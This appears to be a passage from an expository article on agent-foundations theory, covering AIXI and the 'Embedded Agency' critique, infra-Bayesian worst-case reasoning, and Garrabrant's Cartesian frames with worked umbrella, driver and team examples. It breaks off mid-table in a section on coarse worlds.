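# Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesian physicalism: two answers to the fixed boundary between agent and environment

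## The fixed boundary between agent and environment, and why it was questioned

Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesian physicalism are mathematical theories of agency, meaning what it takes for something to hold beliefs, have options and choose among them. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced Cartesian frames in 2020. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of MIRI, and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021. Both theories respond to the assumption, common throughout decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, that the world is permanently divided into an agent and an environment, which exchange only actions and observations. This division is called the fixed boundary, or Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

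The assumption is harmless for many purposes. For example, a chess program can play well without any theory of the computer that runs it. But the assumption causes problems when an agent has to reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

### The cybernetic model

Marcus Hutter, a theorist of artificial intelligence, gave the assumption its standard form in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, under the name "cybernetic agent model". A thermostat that acts once a minute can illustrate the model. Its actions are to set a heater to "on" or "off", and its observations are "cold" and "warm". In each cycle, the thermostat sends an action and the house returns an observation. A history is the record so far, such as on, cold, on, warm. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, such as "start with the heater on, then heat whenever the last reading was cold" or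 "never heat". The environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives the next observation, or probabilities for it.

Over three cycles, the thermostat may have to act after any of 21 histories: the empty history, four histories of one cycle and sixteen of two cycles. It has two possible actions at each, so even this toy example has 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, policies. Fixing a policy in advance means choosing once among all of these, instead of choosing between two actions in each cycle.

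Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, reduce the model to two conditions, that the universe divides crisply into agent and environment, and that the two parts interact only through actions and observations. An actual thermostat meets neither condition, because it is part of the house it heats. A fire can melt it, an owner can rewire it, and its circuit gives off a little heat that reaches its own sensor. The model can represent such events only as unusual sequences of readings, because it places the policy outside the house, where nothing in the house can overwrite it. Neither theory dismisses the model, however. Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) list it as a "conceptual parent" of the new theory, alongside game theory and Judea Pearl's work on causality.

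### AIXI, the ideal form of the model

Hutter's AIXI (2000) puts an ideally rational agent into the cybernetic model. Each observation comes with a numerical reward, and AIXI acts to maximize its expected total reward without knowing at the start which environment it faces.

It learns by Bayesian updating, raising or lowering the probability of each hypothesis according to how strongly that hypothesis predicted what happened. Suppose a thermostat gives equal odds to a working heater, which produces a warm reading nine times in ten, and a broken one, which produces it two times in ten. After one warm reading, the probability of a working heater rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), about 0.82. The agent's starting probabilities come from a simplicity prior, which favours short descriptions. Each hypothesis is a computer program that plays the part of the environment, and a program ℓ bits long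 starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the resulting rule for the action in cycle k as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that output exactly the given observations and rewards when a universal computer U runs them on the actions a₁ to a_m. This excludes any program that disagrees with the history so far, which is all Bayesian updating does when each hypothesis predicts a single outcome. The bracket is the reward still to come, up to the final cycle m. For the remaining cycles, the alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment may return and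 take the best action at each later turn.

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only in this sense, and that another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The result also depends heavily on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the known example of a "dogmatic" prior, under which AIXI strongly expects zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy, and never comes to act optimally. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), presents it more as a formal definition than as an algorithm.

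### The objections in "Embedded Agency"

Demski and Garrabrant wrote out AIXI's formula for contrast in an argument that compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, seeing the screen and pressing the buttons, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. They argue that AIXI is a good theory of Alexei and that nobody has an equally good theory of Emmy.

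Emmy is made of the same stuff as her surroundings. For Alexei, the world is a function, and he chooses by finding the input with the best output. Emmy has no such function. Her action is one more fact about the world, and only one such fact will ever hold, so it is unclear what it means for her to pick an action that is better than the others. The "arg max" in AIXI's formula relies on this comparison having a clear meaning.

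She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Bayesian learning normally assumes realizability, meaning that the prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability. Without realizability, a Bayesian with the simplicity prior still predicts any stretch of data at most about ℓ bits worse than any given program of ℓ bits, whether or not that program is true. But this guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the probabilities may oscillate forever, and that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all need realizability. Realizability fails in a world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it can consider.

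Copies of an agent raise another problem. If two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences, whether one should reason as though its decision controls both depends on where we draw the boundary around the agent. The cybernetic model fixes that boundary in advance, so it leaves no room for this question.

Finally, Emmy is made of parts that she or someone else can alter, so she has to ask whether the next version of her will still pursue her goals. The parts can also work against each other. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world sets up a subagent to make money, and the subagent proposes plans that would make money but wreck the world.

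Demski and Garrabrant worry that AIXI explains rationality only by making the agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about, which a physical agent can never be. They do not object that AIXI is too slow to run, because they support studying unrunnable models to understand a phenomenon.

For years, people in the field mostly assumed that AIXI could not simply absorb these points. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tested this assumption in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They tried the most obvious repair, an agent that models its actions and observations together, as products of the same laws, and placed it in a very simple environment where the reward just repeats the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1. They proved that there is an infinite sequence of actions on which the repaired agent fails to learn even this environment. However, an adversary picks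 the sequence, and the agent's own policy might never produce it. A slightly adjusted version does learn every deterministic computable environment in the long run. Wyeth and Hutter think well of another variant, reflective AIXI, in which a special randomising oracle lets equally powerful agents appear in one another's hypotheses, though these agents still need unlimited computing power. Orseau and Ring (2012) had made a more radical attempt in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, where the environment itself computes the agent and can rewrite it. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this model assumes too little to be a useful theory.

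### Access to one's own source code

Much of this discussion supposes an agent that can reason about its own program. A program can obtain its own text by quining, even though that text can't contain a full copy of itself plus other code. The following instruction shows how quining works: Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following the instruction reproduces it in full. A program built the same way can reconstruct its own text and, instead of printing it, pass it to another of its routines to reason about.

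An agent can have the text of its own program without knowing what the program will do. If the program simulates itself to find out, the simulation starts another simulation, and so on without end. Kosoy gave another reason in a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP: an agent that hears a prediction of its own action may do the opposite.

Partial self-knowledge also causes problems. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant work through, an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, so the expected value conditional on taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

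An agent that works by proof can do worse. Suppose it has its own source code and that of its small universe, and searches for proofs of what each choice would yield. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 yields more, and otherwise it takes the $10. One sentence it could try to prove is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If a proof existed, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. The agent can therefore prove that the sentence is true if it has a proof. Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove this about a sentence, one can prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

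Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that their theory also assumes access to an agent's source code, which they treat as a program that takes a history as input and returns an action. Running that program on a particular history is a definite computation, so one can ask whether a given universe carries it out. This is a more modest use of source code than predicting the agent's choice.

### Knightian uncertainty and the worst case

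Under physicalism, an agent also needs a way to hold beliefs about a world too large for it to model in full. Physicalism represents what the agent does not know, called Knightian uncertainty, with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

Suppose a farmer can harvest a crop worth 60 today or wait until tomorrow, when it will be worth 100 unless hail destroys it tonight. One forecast puts the chance of hail at 0.1, another puts it at 0.6, and the farmer has no reason to trust one over the other.

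| | Expected value if hail has probability 0.1 | Expected value if hail has probability 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest today | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 90 | 40 | 40 |

The worst-case rule judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest, so the farmer harvests today. (For losses, the same rule minimizes the largest expected loss.) A Bayesian who gave the forecasts equal weight would put the chance of hail at 0.35, value waiting at 65, and wait. Adding every probability between 0.1 and 0.6 to the farmer's set doesn't change the worst-case choice, because the value of waiting, 100(1 − p), is linear in the hail probability p and is therefore lowest at one end of the range.

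In a second interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy used an endless sequence of bits to explain the problem with averaging the forecasts, as a Bayesian does. Suppose the even-numbered bits follow a simple pattern and the odd-numbered ones follow nothing the agent could ever compute. A Bayesian has to assign some probabilities to the odd bits, those probabilities will be wrong, and the error can keep the agent from settling on the right pattern even for the even bits. A set of distributions can specify the pattern for the even bits and leave the odd ones entirely open. As long as the truth lies somewhere in the set, the agent can count on getting at least the worst-case value.

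This costs the farmer something, if the two forecasts really do deserve equal trust. But the pessimism has limits. In infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of learning and decision under Knightian uncertainty, the agent still has an ordinary prior over hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent takes the worst case inside each one before averaging across them:

$$\max_\pi \sum_h P(h)\, \min_{\mu \in h} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[u]$$

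Here π is a policy, P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, μ is a member of the set h, and u is the agent's utility. Infra-Bayesianism in this form addresses the problem that an agent is smaller than its world, but it keeps the fixed boundary, with the agent outside the world.

### Two strategies

Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* keeps a boundary between agent and environment but treats it as one of many ways to divide the same set of possible worlds. According to *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), the theory takes as basic an agent's ability to choose freely from a set of available actions. Inputs, outputs and time are then to be derived from how the agent's choices combine with the environment's.

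Kosoy and Appel remove the fixed boundary between agent and environment. Their hypotheses describe the physical universe and the outputs of programs without taking any agent's point of view. The agent knows its own source code and works out which inputs the universe runs that code on. It should expect to observe those inputs.

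## Cartesian frames: the boundary as one way of dividing the possible worlds

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant objects to theories that fix one division between agent and environment and one set of variables for describing the world, with no way to switch to others. People routinely switch between such descriptions. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarized the theory in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020), gives the example of a sports team. If the team is the agent, the environment consists of the playing field and the other team. If a single player is the agent, the environment also includes that player's teammates. Both descriptions are correct, and each suits some questions better.

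A single division between agent and environment is a problem because an agent's outputs can be described in several ways. A thermostat's output could be the position of a switch, the current through the heater or a warm living room, and a theory that takes outputs as basic has to pick one of these at the start. Garrabrant instead asks which facts about the world an agent can force to be true or false, and all three can be such facts. He hopes that if notions such as "action" and "observation" are derived from something simpler, they can also hold partly or approximately, so that less depends on exactly where one draws the line.

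### Frames as matrices

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of options for the environment, and the function · gives the world a·e that results from the agent's option a together with the environment's option e. A finite frame is easiest to read as a matrix. Each row is an option for the agent, each column is an option for the environment, and each entry is a world. The same world may appear in several places.

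An option in A can be a single action or a whole policy, though Garrabrant prefers to describe it as a way the agent can choose to be. The options in E do not have to be anyone's choices, and he suggests reading E as the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior". The definition does not include time, probabilities or goals. It describes what the agent could do, but not what it will or should do.

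A Cartesian frame over W is what mathematicians call a Chu space over W, which consists of two sets and a function that assigns an element of W to each pair of elements, one from each set. The name comes from Po-Hsiang Chu, who described a more general construction in 1979, in an appendix to a monograph by Michael Barr. According to *Big Toy Models* (Abramsky, 2009), Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher introduced the version with plain sets independently in 1991 and called its objects "games". Abramsky applies Chu spaces to quantum physics. In his application, one set holds the states of a physical system, the other holds yes-or-no questions about it, and the function gives the probability of a "yes" for each state and question.

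The identification is useful because Chu spaces come with a standard method of comparison. A morphism from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) over the same worlds is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F$$

The function g turns each option of the first agent into an option of the second agent, and h turns each option of the second environment into an option of the first environment. The equation requires that applying g to the agent's option lead to the same world as applying h to the environment's option. If a morphism exists, the second agent is at least as strong as the first, in the sense that it has a counterpart for everything the first can do. Garrabrant and colleagues also treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only in repeated rows or columns, because a repeated row adds nothing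 to what the agent can bring about.

### What an agent can control and observe

A fact such as "it rains" corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it holds. Four properties of such sets replace the outputs and inputs of the cybernetic model.

S is **ensurable** if the agent has an option that leads to a world in S whatever the environment's option, so some row of the matrix lies entirely inside S. It is **preventable** if some row lies entirely outside S, and **controllable** if it is both ensurable and preventable. These properties are the counterparts of outputs.

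S is **observable**, the counterpart of an input, if the agent can follow any one option when the actual world is in S and any other when it is not. In symbols, for every pair of options a₀ and a₁ there must be an option a such that, for every e in E,

$$a \cdot e \in S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e, \qquad a \cdot e \notin S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$$

The condition tests whether a·e, the world that results from the conditional option itself, is in S. This matters later because the agent's choice could affect whether the world is in S.

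Garrabrant's main example is an agent that may carry an umbrella. The environment has two options, rain (r) and sun (s), and the agent has two, umbrella (u) and no umbrella (n). There are four worlds, such as ur, in which the agent has an umbrella and it rains. Without a forecast, the frame is:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

The first row lies inside {ur, us}, the set of worlds with an umbrella, and the second row lies outside it. So the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, and {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are the only controllable sets. The agent can't control the rain, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one. It can't observe the rain either, because that would require, among other things, an option that matches u when it rains and n when it doesn't, and the matrix has no row ur, ns. The only observable sets are the empty set and W,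 which don't distinguish any world from another.

Now suppose the agent sees a reliable forecast before leaving home. The worlds and the columns stay the same, but the agent gains two options:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** (always carry) | ur | us |
| **n** (never carry) | nr | ns |
| **u↔r** (carry only if it rains) | ur | ns |
| **u↔s** (carry only if it is sunny) | nr | us |

Rain is now observable because, for any two rows, the matrix contains a row that matches the first in the rain column and the second in the sun column. For example, copying u↔r in the rain and u↔s in the sun gives ur, us, the row for always carrying the umbrella. The agent controls two more sets, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}. This means it controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, although it still can't control the weather.

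The matrix does not distinguish basic actions from policies built out of them. One could treat "carry" and "don't carry" as the basic actions and the other two rows as policies, but Garrabrant points out that one could equally start from "match the rain" and "match the sun". "Always carry" would then be the complicated policy of matching the rain if it rains and matching the sun if it doesn't.

Garrabrant's slides also present the forecast frame as the product of two smaller frames, one in which it always rains and one in which it is always sunny. In a product, the agent picks one option for each frame, and the environment's option determines which frame applies. The product here has 2 × 2 = 4 rows and 1 + 1 = 2 columns, with the same entries as above. Seeing the forecast therefore amounts to making a separate choice for each kind of weather.

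Game theorists study a similar difference. In *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (2024), Vannucci represents the rules of games as Chu spaces and uses two standard notions of what a group of players can bring about. Under α-effectiveness, the group has one strategy that secures a result against every strategy of the other players. This worst-case guarantee has the same form as ensurability. Under β-effectiveness, the group can secure the result against each strategy of the others, but may need a different reply each time. Without a forecast, the umbrella agent can match the weather only in the weaker β sense, since each kind of weather has a suitable option but no single option suits both. With the forecast, the agent can match the weather in the α sense.

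In the third version, a meteor may strike the earth before the agent is born. This adds a fifth world, m, and a new column, also called m, to the forecast frame. Every entry in that column is m, because there is no agent to affect the outcome.

| | No forecast | Forecast | Forecast and possible meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of worlds in total | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Ensurable sets | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Controllable sets | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} | none |
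| Observable sets | only the empty set and W | also {ur, nr} and {us, ns} | {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, {m} and all their unions |

Adding the meteor leaves no controllable sets. Every row now contains m, so an ensurable set must include m and a preventable set must exclude it, which means no set can be both. The agent can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which says that it has an umbrella unless a meteor strikes. But it can't prevent this, because a meteor strike would make it true.

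This is awkward for a theory that treats controllable sets as outputs. Any real agent might never have existed, and a frame that included this possibility would leave the agent with no outputs. Garrabrant mentions that one could avoid this by counting ensurable sets as outputs instead, or by deleting the meteor column and considering what the agent controls if no meteor strikes. The second option works well here and returns the ordinary forecast frame. But what an agent controls then depends on which columns the modeller leaves out, and the definitions give no rule for choosing them.

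### Why no set is both controllable and observable

Garrabrant proves that, in all three versions, no set is both controllable and observable if the frame's environment has at least one option.

1. Choose any option e of the environment. There is one, because E is not empty.
2. Since S is preventable, the agent has an option a₀ such that a₀·e is outside S.
3. Since S is ensurable, the agent has an option a₁ such that a₁·e is inside S.
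4. Since S is observable, the agent has an option a that copies a₀ when the world is in S and a₁ when it is not.
5. If a·e is in S, then a·e equals a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, then a·e equals a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so S can't be both.

The option in step 4 amounts to "make S false if it is true, and true if it is false". No row could fit that description, so the agent cannot have such an option. An agent that heard a prediction of its own action and did the opposite would create the same kind of problem.

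Steps 2 to 5 need only one column that contains a world inside S and a world outside it. So the argument proves the slightly stronger result that if S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Shah reads this as requiring the environment to have all the control over an observable fact. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because in the umbrella frame without a forecast, one column is all rain and the other all sun, and the agent still can't observe the rain.

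This also means that a set can be both observable and ensurable only if it contains every world in the matrix. An ensurable set has a member in every column, and if the set is also observable, every column lies entirely inside it. So if an agent can both observe a fact and guarantee it, the fact was inevitable.

The theorem fails if the matrix has at least one row but the environment has no options. The matrix then has no entries, so any statement about all of its entries is automatically true, and every set of worlds is ensurable, preventable and observable at once.

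Garrabrant sees the theorem as a first hint of time. The facts an agent can observe behave as though they came before the facts it controls, even though the definition of a frame includes no notion of before or after.

### Observing without sensing

In a frame, an agent can observe S if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when S holds and the second when S doesn't. Observing is therefore a closure property of the whole set of options, whereas in everyday speech it is an event, such as reading a thermometer.

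The idea is older than Cartesian frames. The essay *Knowledge is Freedom* (2018) proposed that to know a fact is to have a set of available policies that is closed under "if" statements about that fact. In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that decisions seemed a poor basis for defining knowledge. One reply is to imagine a world in which people can do magic if and only if they believe they can. They ought to believe it because the belief benefits them, which is a reason from decision theory and not from evidence. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that an account of good beliefs can't always come before an account of good decisions.

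The definition has odd consequences at the extremes. Consider a bystander with a single option in a frame with four columns, one for each of the worlds ur, nr, us and ns. The bystander controls nothing, but all 16 sets of worlds are observable. The test requires that the agent be able to combine any two of its options, and combining a single option with itself gives the same option. In this sense, a thermostat with a jammed switch would observe next year's weather. Swapping the rows and columns gives an agent with four options and an environment with one. This agent controls every set except the empty set and W, and it observes only those two, which are trivial.

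Garrabrant accepts both results. In a theory about choices, the nearest thing to an input is a fact that an agent can condition its choices on, and an agent without choices meets this requirement vacuously for every fact. The agent that controls everything fails to meet it because it could always use its control to falsify the fact it was supposed to condition on. The same convention explains why the umbrella agent "observes" the meteor that prevents its birth. One could rule out these cases by also requiring, as a commenter on *Knowledge is Freedom* suggested, that an agent be able to demonstrate its knowledge by having some policy that acts differently depending on the fact. An agent with one option could not do this. Garrabrant's 2020 definition does not include this requirement.

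Even for ordinary agents, "observable" in Garrabrant's sense can be stricter than "the agent has information about it", or much weaker. If the agent with the forecast loses the option of carrying the umbrella only when it is sunny, which no sensible person would use, rain is no longer observable, because one of the conditional policies is missing. Yet the agent still sees the forecast and can still carry the umbrella only when it rains. Adding an option can also make rain unobservable. An agent whose only option is to carry an umbrella observes everything, but it stops observing rain once it can also leave the umbrella at home.

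The definition does capture one feature of knowledge that the cybernetic model handles less directly. If an agent can observe S and T, it can also observe whether both hold, whether either holds and whether S fails. For example, an agent that observes whether it is raining and whether it is Sunday also observes whether it is a rainy Sunday. Models of agents usually separate raw sensory data from what the agent can infer from them, but in a frame everything that follows logically from the observable facts is also observable.

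### What the theory tries to derive

Garrabrant sums up his method as applying reasoning like Judea Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's. He sets out the parallel as follows:

| Theory | What one starts with | What one works out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's causal models | A joint distribution over some variables | A diagram of what causes what |
| Game theory | A table of strategies (the normal form) | A tree of moves (the extensive form) |
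| Cartesian frames | A matrix of options and worlds | What the agent controls and observes, its subagents, and time |

A joint probability distribution gives the probability of every combination of values of some variables. It doesn't specify which variables cause which, but Pearl showed that its patterns often make it possible to infer something about the direction of causation. Suppose two faults in a machine occur independently, and an alarm sounds when at least one occurs. The faults are uncorrelated overall, but when the alarm sounds, learning that one fault is absent makes the other certain. If this pattern isn't a coincidence, it rules out the alarm as a cause of the faults.

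The mathematical parallel with games is closer. An extensive-form game is a tree that records who moves when and what each player knows at that point. A normal-form game is a table that gives the players' payoffs for each combination of complete strategies. A Cartesian frame is the same kind of table with possible worlds in place of payoffs. Turning a tree into a table is routine, but Garrabrant wants to recover the tree from the table, using only the pattern of entries.

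His example is the ultimatum game. One player offers the other 6 or 3 out of a total of 12, and the second player accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. The second player has four strategies: accept either offer, refuse both, accept only the 6, or accept only the 3. If the worlds record both the offer and the response, the second player's frame has four rows and two columns, with the same pattern of entries as the umbrella frame with a forecast, but with offers in place of weather. Even without labels, someone could work out from this matrix that the second player can respond to the offer, and therefore that the offer comes first. What is observable depends on how finely one describes the worlds. If the entries recorded only payoffs, every refusal would look the same, and no one could work this out from the matrix.

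Garrabrant stresses one philosophical difference from Pearl. Pearl's analysis starts with a list of variables, while Garrabrant wants to derive the variables too, or to allow several incompatible lists, and in this respect a frame assumes less than Pearl's analysis does.

In another respect, a Cartesian frame starts from more information than Pearl's method does. Pearl's method starts from a joint distribution, which one can estimate by watching what happens. Observation is not enough to fill in the matrix of a frame, because the agent takes only one option and most of the entries describe worlds that never occur. Pearl's method is meant to answer questions of the form "what would have happened if", whereas the function · in a frame already contains such answers. Garrabrant says that the comparison with Pearl explains why the project is interesting better than it explains the project's form.

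### Free choice as a starting point

In these derivations, Garrabrant takes three things as basic: free choice among options, the ways in which those options correspond to histories of the world, and a notion of when two histories count as the same at a coarser level of description. Free choice is philosophically the most important of the three. Garrabrant and colleagues connect it with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases".

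In Newcomb's problem, whether the agent controls the contents of a box depends on how someone draws the matrix. A predictor has put money in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box, which holds a small sum. Garrabrant and colleagues give the usual matrix, with two rows (take one box, take both) and two columns (the opaque box is full, it is empty). The matrix has an entry for every combination of row and column, so it includes a world in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one full. In this frame the agent can't control what is in the opaque box. But someone who thinks the predictor is infallible could draw a matrix with the same two rows and a single column, "the prediction is correct". Its only entries are the world in which the agent takes one box and finds money in it, and the world in which the agent takes both and finds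 the opaque one empty. The agent then does control whether the opaque box is full. Both matrices satisfy the definition of a Cartesian frame, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

The framework also doesn't determine which things are agents. Shah illustrates this with a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the polar ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if the atmosphere traps sunlight and the ice sheets melt, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool if neither does. By Garrabrant's definitions, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot, though it controls nothing. Shah warns readers not to expect a method for looking at a neural network and finding agents inside it.

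Shah concludes from the assumption of free choice that the theory can't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. Suppose the columns are the possible initial states of the universe, and the laws fix everything the agent does in each of them. The agent then has a single row, because there is only one thing it will do in each column. This is the bystander's frame again, where the agent controls nothing and "observes" everything. The definitions still apply, but they don't make any useful distinctions here.

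Shah gives both the objection and a reply, which is that a frame models agency from the inside. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella has to treat both options as open in order to compare them, whatever physics implies. If we describe some part of the world as making choices, then a frame is a suitable description of the situation from that part's point of view. Garrabrant similarly presents the theory as adding a first-person perspective to a third-person set of possible worlds.

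This is a good defence of frames as a language for describing choices that someone has already identified. It doesn't answer Demski and Garrabrant's question about what choosing means for Emmy, because a frame starts with her options already listed as rows.

*Knowledge is Freedom* acknowledges the same gap with the sentence "I don't know what the coulds are", and calls it annoying that a definition of knowledge should depend on something as confusing as free will. A reply in the discussion tentatively suggests that an agent "could" do whatever some underlying process of proof can't rule out. An agent's options would then reflect the limits of its reasoning about itself, and they could exist in a fully deterministic world. An agent that proved which action it would take would lose its other options.

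## Redrawing the boundary: subagents, coarser descriptions and time

Garrabrant's theory makes the boundary movable by giving exact rules for turning one frame into others. For example, the rules allow a move from a team to one of its members, or from a detailed description of the world to a rougher one. The theory does not explain where an agent's options come from, so someone has to supply the first frame.

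### When two frames count as the same

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate morphisms between frames with a driver who has to choose a road without knowing the weather. The worlds here are numbers that measure how much she likes each outcome:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At first she knows only the seaside road and the highway, so her frame has two rows. Then she discovers a country road, which has a nice view and is as fast as the highway in any weather. A morphism leads from the smaller frame to the larger one, because every option in the smaller frame has a counterpart in the larger one. No morphism leads back, because the country road would need a counterpart worth 6, and the smaller frame doesn't contain a 6.

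If she also discovered a second highway just like the first, her new frame would be equivalent to the old one, because the two would differ only in a repeated row. Frames that differ only in their labels are equivalent too. This is called biextensional equivalence, and the theory generally treats equivalent frames as the same.

### Subagents

The driver who knows two roads is a subagent of the driver who knows three. Garrabrant and colleagues call it an **additive** subagent because it faces the same environment with fewer options, so adding options restores the larger agent. An additive subagent can also represent an agent after a commitment. If the driver knows all three roads but promises not to take the country road, the promise deletes the bottom row. The umbrella agent without a forecast is also an additive subagent of the one with a forecast, as if it had promised to ignore the forecast.

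A **multiplicative** subagent is like a member of a team. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to bring an umbrella on a walk. The worlds record who brings one (A, B, AB or 0 for nobody) and whether there is rain (r) or sun (s). The team's frame is:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **both bring one** | ABr | ABs |
| **only Ana** | Ar | As |
| **only Ben** | Br | Bs |
| **neither** | 0r | 0s |

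For Ana alone, Ben is part of the environment:

| | Ben brings one, rain | Ben brings one, sun | Ben doesn't, rain | Ben doesn't, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana brings one** | ABr | ABs | Ar | As |
| **Ana doesn't** | Br | Bs | 0r | 0s |

Both matrices contain the same eight worlds, but Ben's decision has moved from the rows to the columns. The team controls whether there is at least one umbrella. Ana can ensure this by bringing hers, but she can't prevent it, because Ben may bring his. The team can also ensure or prevent having exactly one umbrella, but Ana alone can do neither.

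The general definition covers both kinds. An agent C is a subagent of D if C's frame is equivalent to one of the form

$$a \diamond (f, e) = (a \bullet f) \cdot e$$

Here a is an option for C, f is what the rest of D does, and a • f is the option for D that they form together. D's frame maps this option and e, the outside environment's contribution, to a world. The subagent is additive if f can take only one value, and multiplicative if every option for D arises from some pair of a and f.

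Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent is a multiplicative subagent of an additive one. The larger agent first commits to the options that arise as some a • f, and then splits into parts. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that Ben will leave his umbrella at home whenever Ana brings hers. The team has then committed to three of its four options, and Ana is a member of the team limited to those three.

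This gives a precise way to describe the structure of a company, in which a personal assistant may be a subagent of the sales department but not of the finance department. It helps less with the subagent in *Embedded Agency* that makes money by wrecking the world, because that problem concerns a conflict of goals and frames describe only what agents can do. Garrabrant and colleagues ask which members of a group it is most important to keep aligned with the group's values, but they leave probability and a full treatment of utility to future work.

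### Four ways to move the line

Each kind of subagent comes from an operation on the matrix, and each operation has a counterpart on the environment's side.

| Operation | Change to the matrix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | Delete some rows | The driver rules out the country road |
| Assuming | Delete some columns | We suppose that no meteor strikes |
| Externalizing | Move part of the agent's choice into the columns | A teammate becomes part of the environment |
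| Internalizing | Move part of the environment's choice into the rows | A new player joins the team |

Under the assumption that no meteor strikes, the umbrella agent regains its four controllable sets. Such an assumption deletes columns, which can never reduce an agent's control because each row then has fewer entries to check. A modeller can therefore make an agent look more powerful by assuming more about its environment.

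The example of Ana simplifies externalizing. In the exact version, we sort the agent's options into groups. The environment picks the group, and the agent decides in advance which option it would take from each. If we sort the team's four options by what Ana does, the remaining agent is Ben, who now has four options: to bring an umbrella always, never, only if Ana does, or only if she doesn't. He acts as though he could see her decision before making his own. Garrabrant later uses this to represent the passage of time.

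### How finely one describes the worlds

Moving between levels of description is an old concern in decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in a simplified "small world" would still be best in a more detailed one. In Garrabrant's theory, simplifying a frame means replacing each world in the matrix with a coarser version. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who gets chocolate if it is available and they ask for it, and otherwise gets an apple or an orange. The frame has four columns, two for each fruit, one with chocolate available and one without. If each world is reduced to how much the person enjoys the snack, and they enjoy both fruits equally, each apple column becomes identical to the matching orange column, and two columns are enough.

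Coarsening can also change what an agent observes. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in Garrabrant's sequence on frames, a computer receives a number and says whether it is prime. Working out the answer makes the computer hot. The worlds record whether the number is prime, whether the answer is right and whether the computer is hot:

| | The number is prime | The number isn't prime |
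|---|---|---|
| **Work it out, answer correctly** | right, hot | right, hot |
| **Work it out, answer wrongly** | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| **Say "prime" without thinking** | right, cool | wrong, cool |
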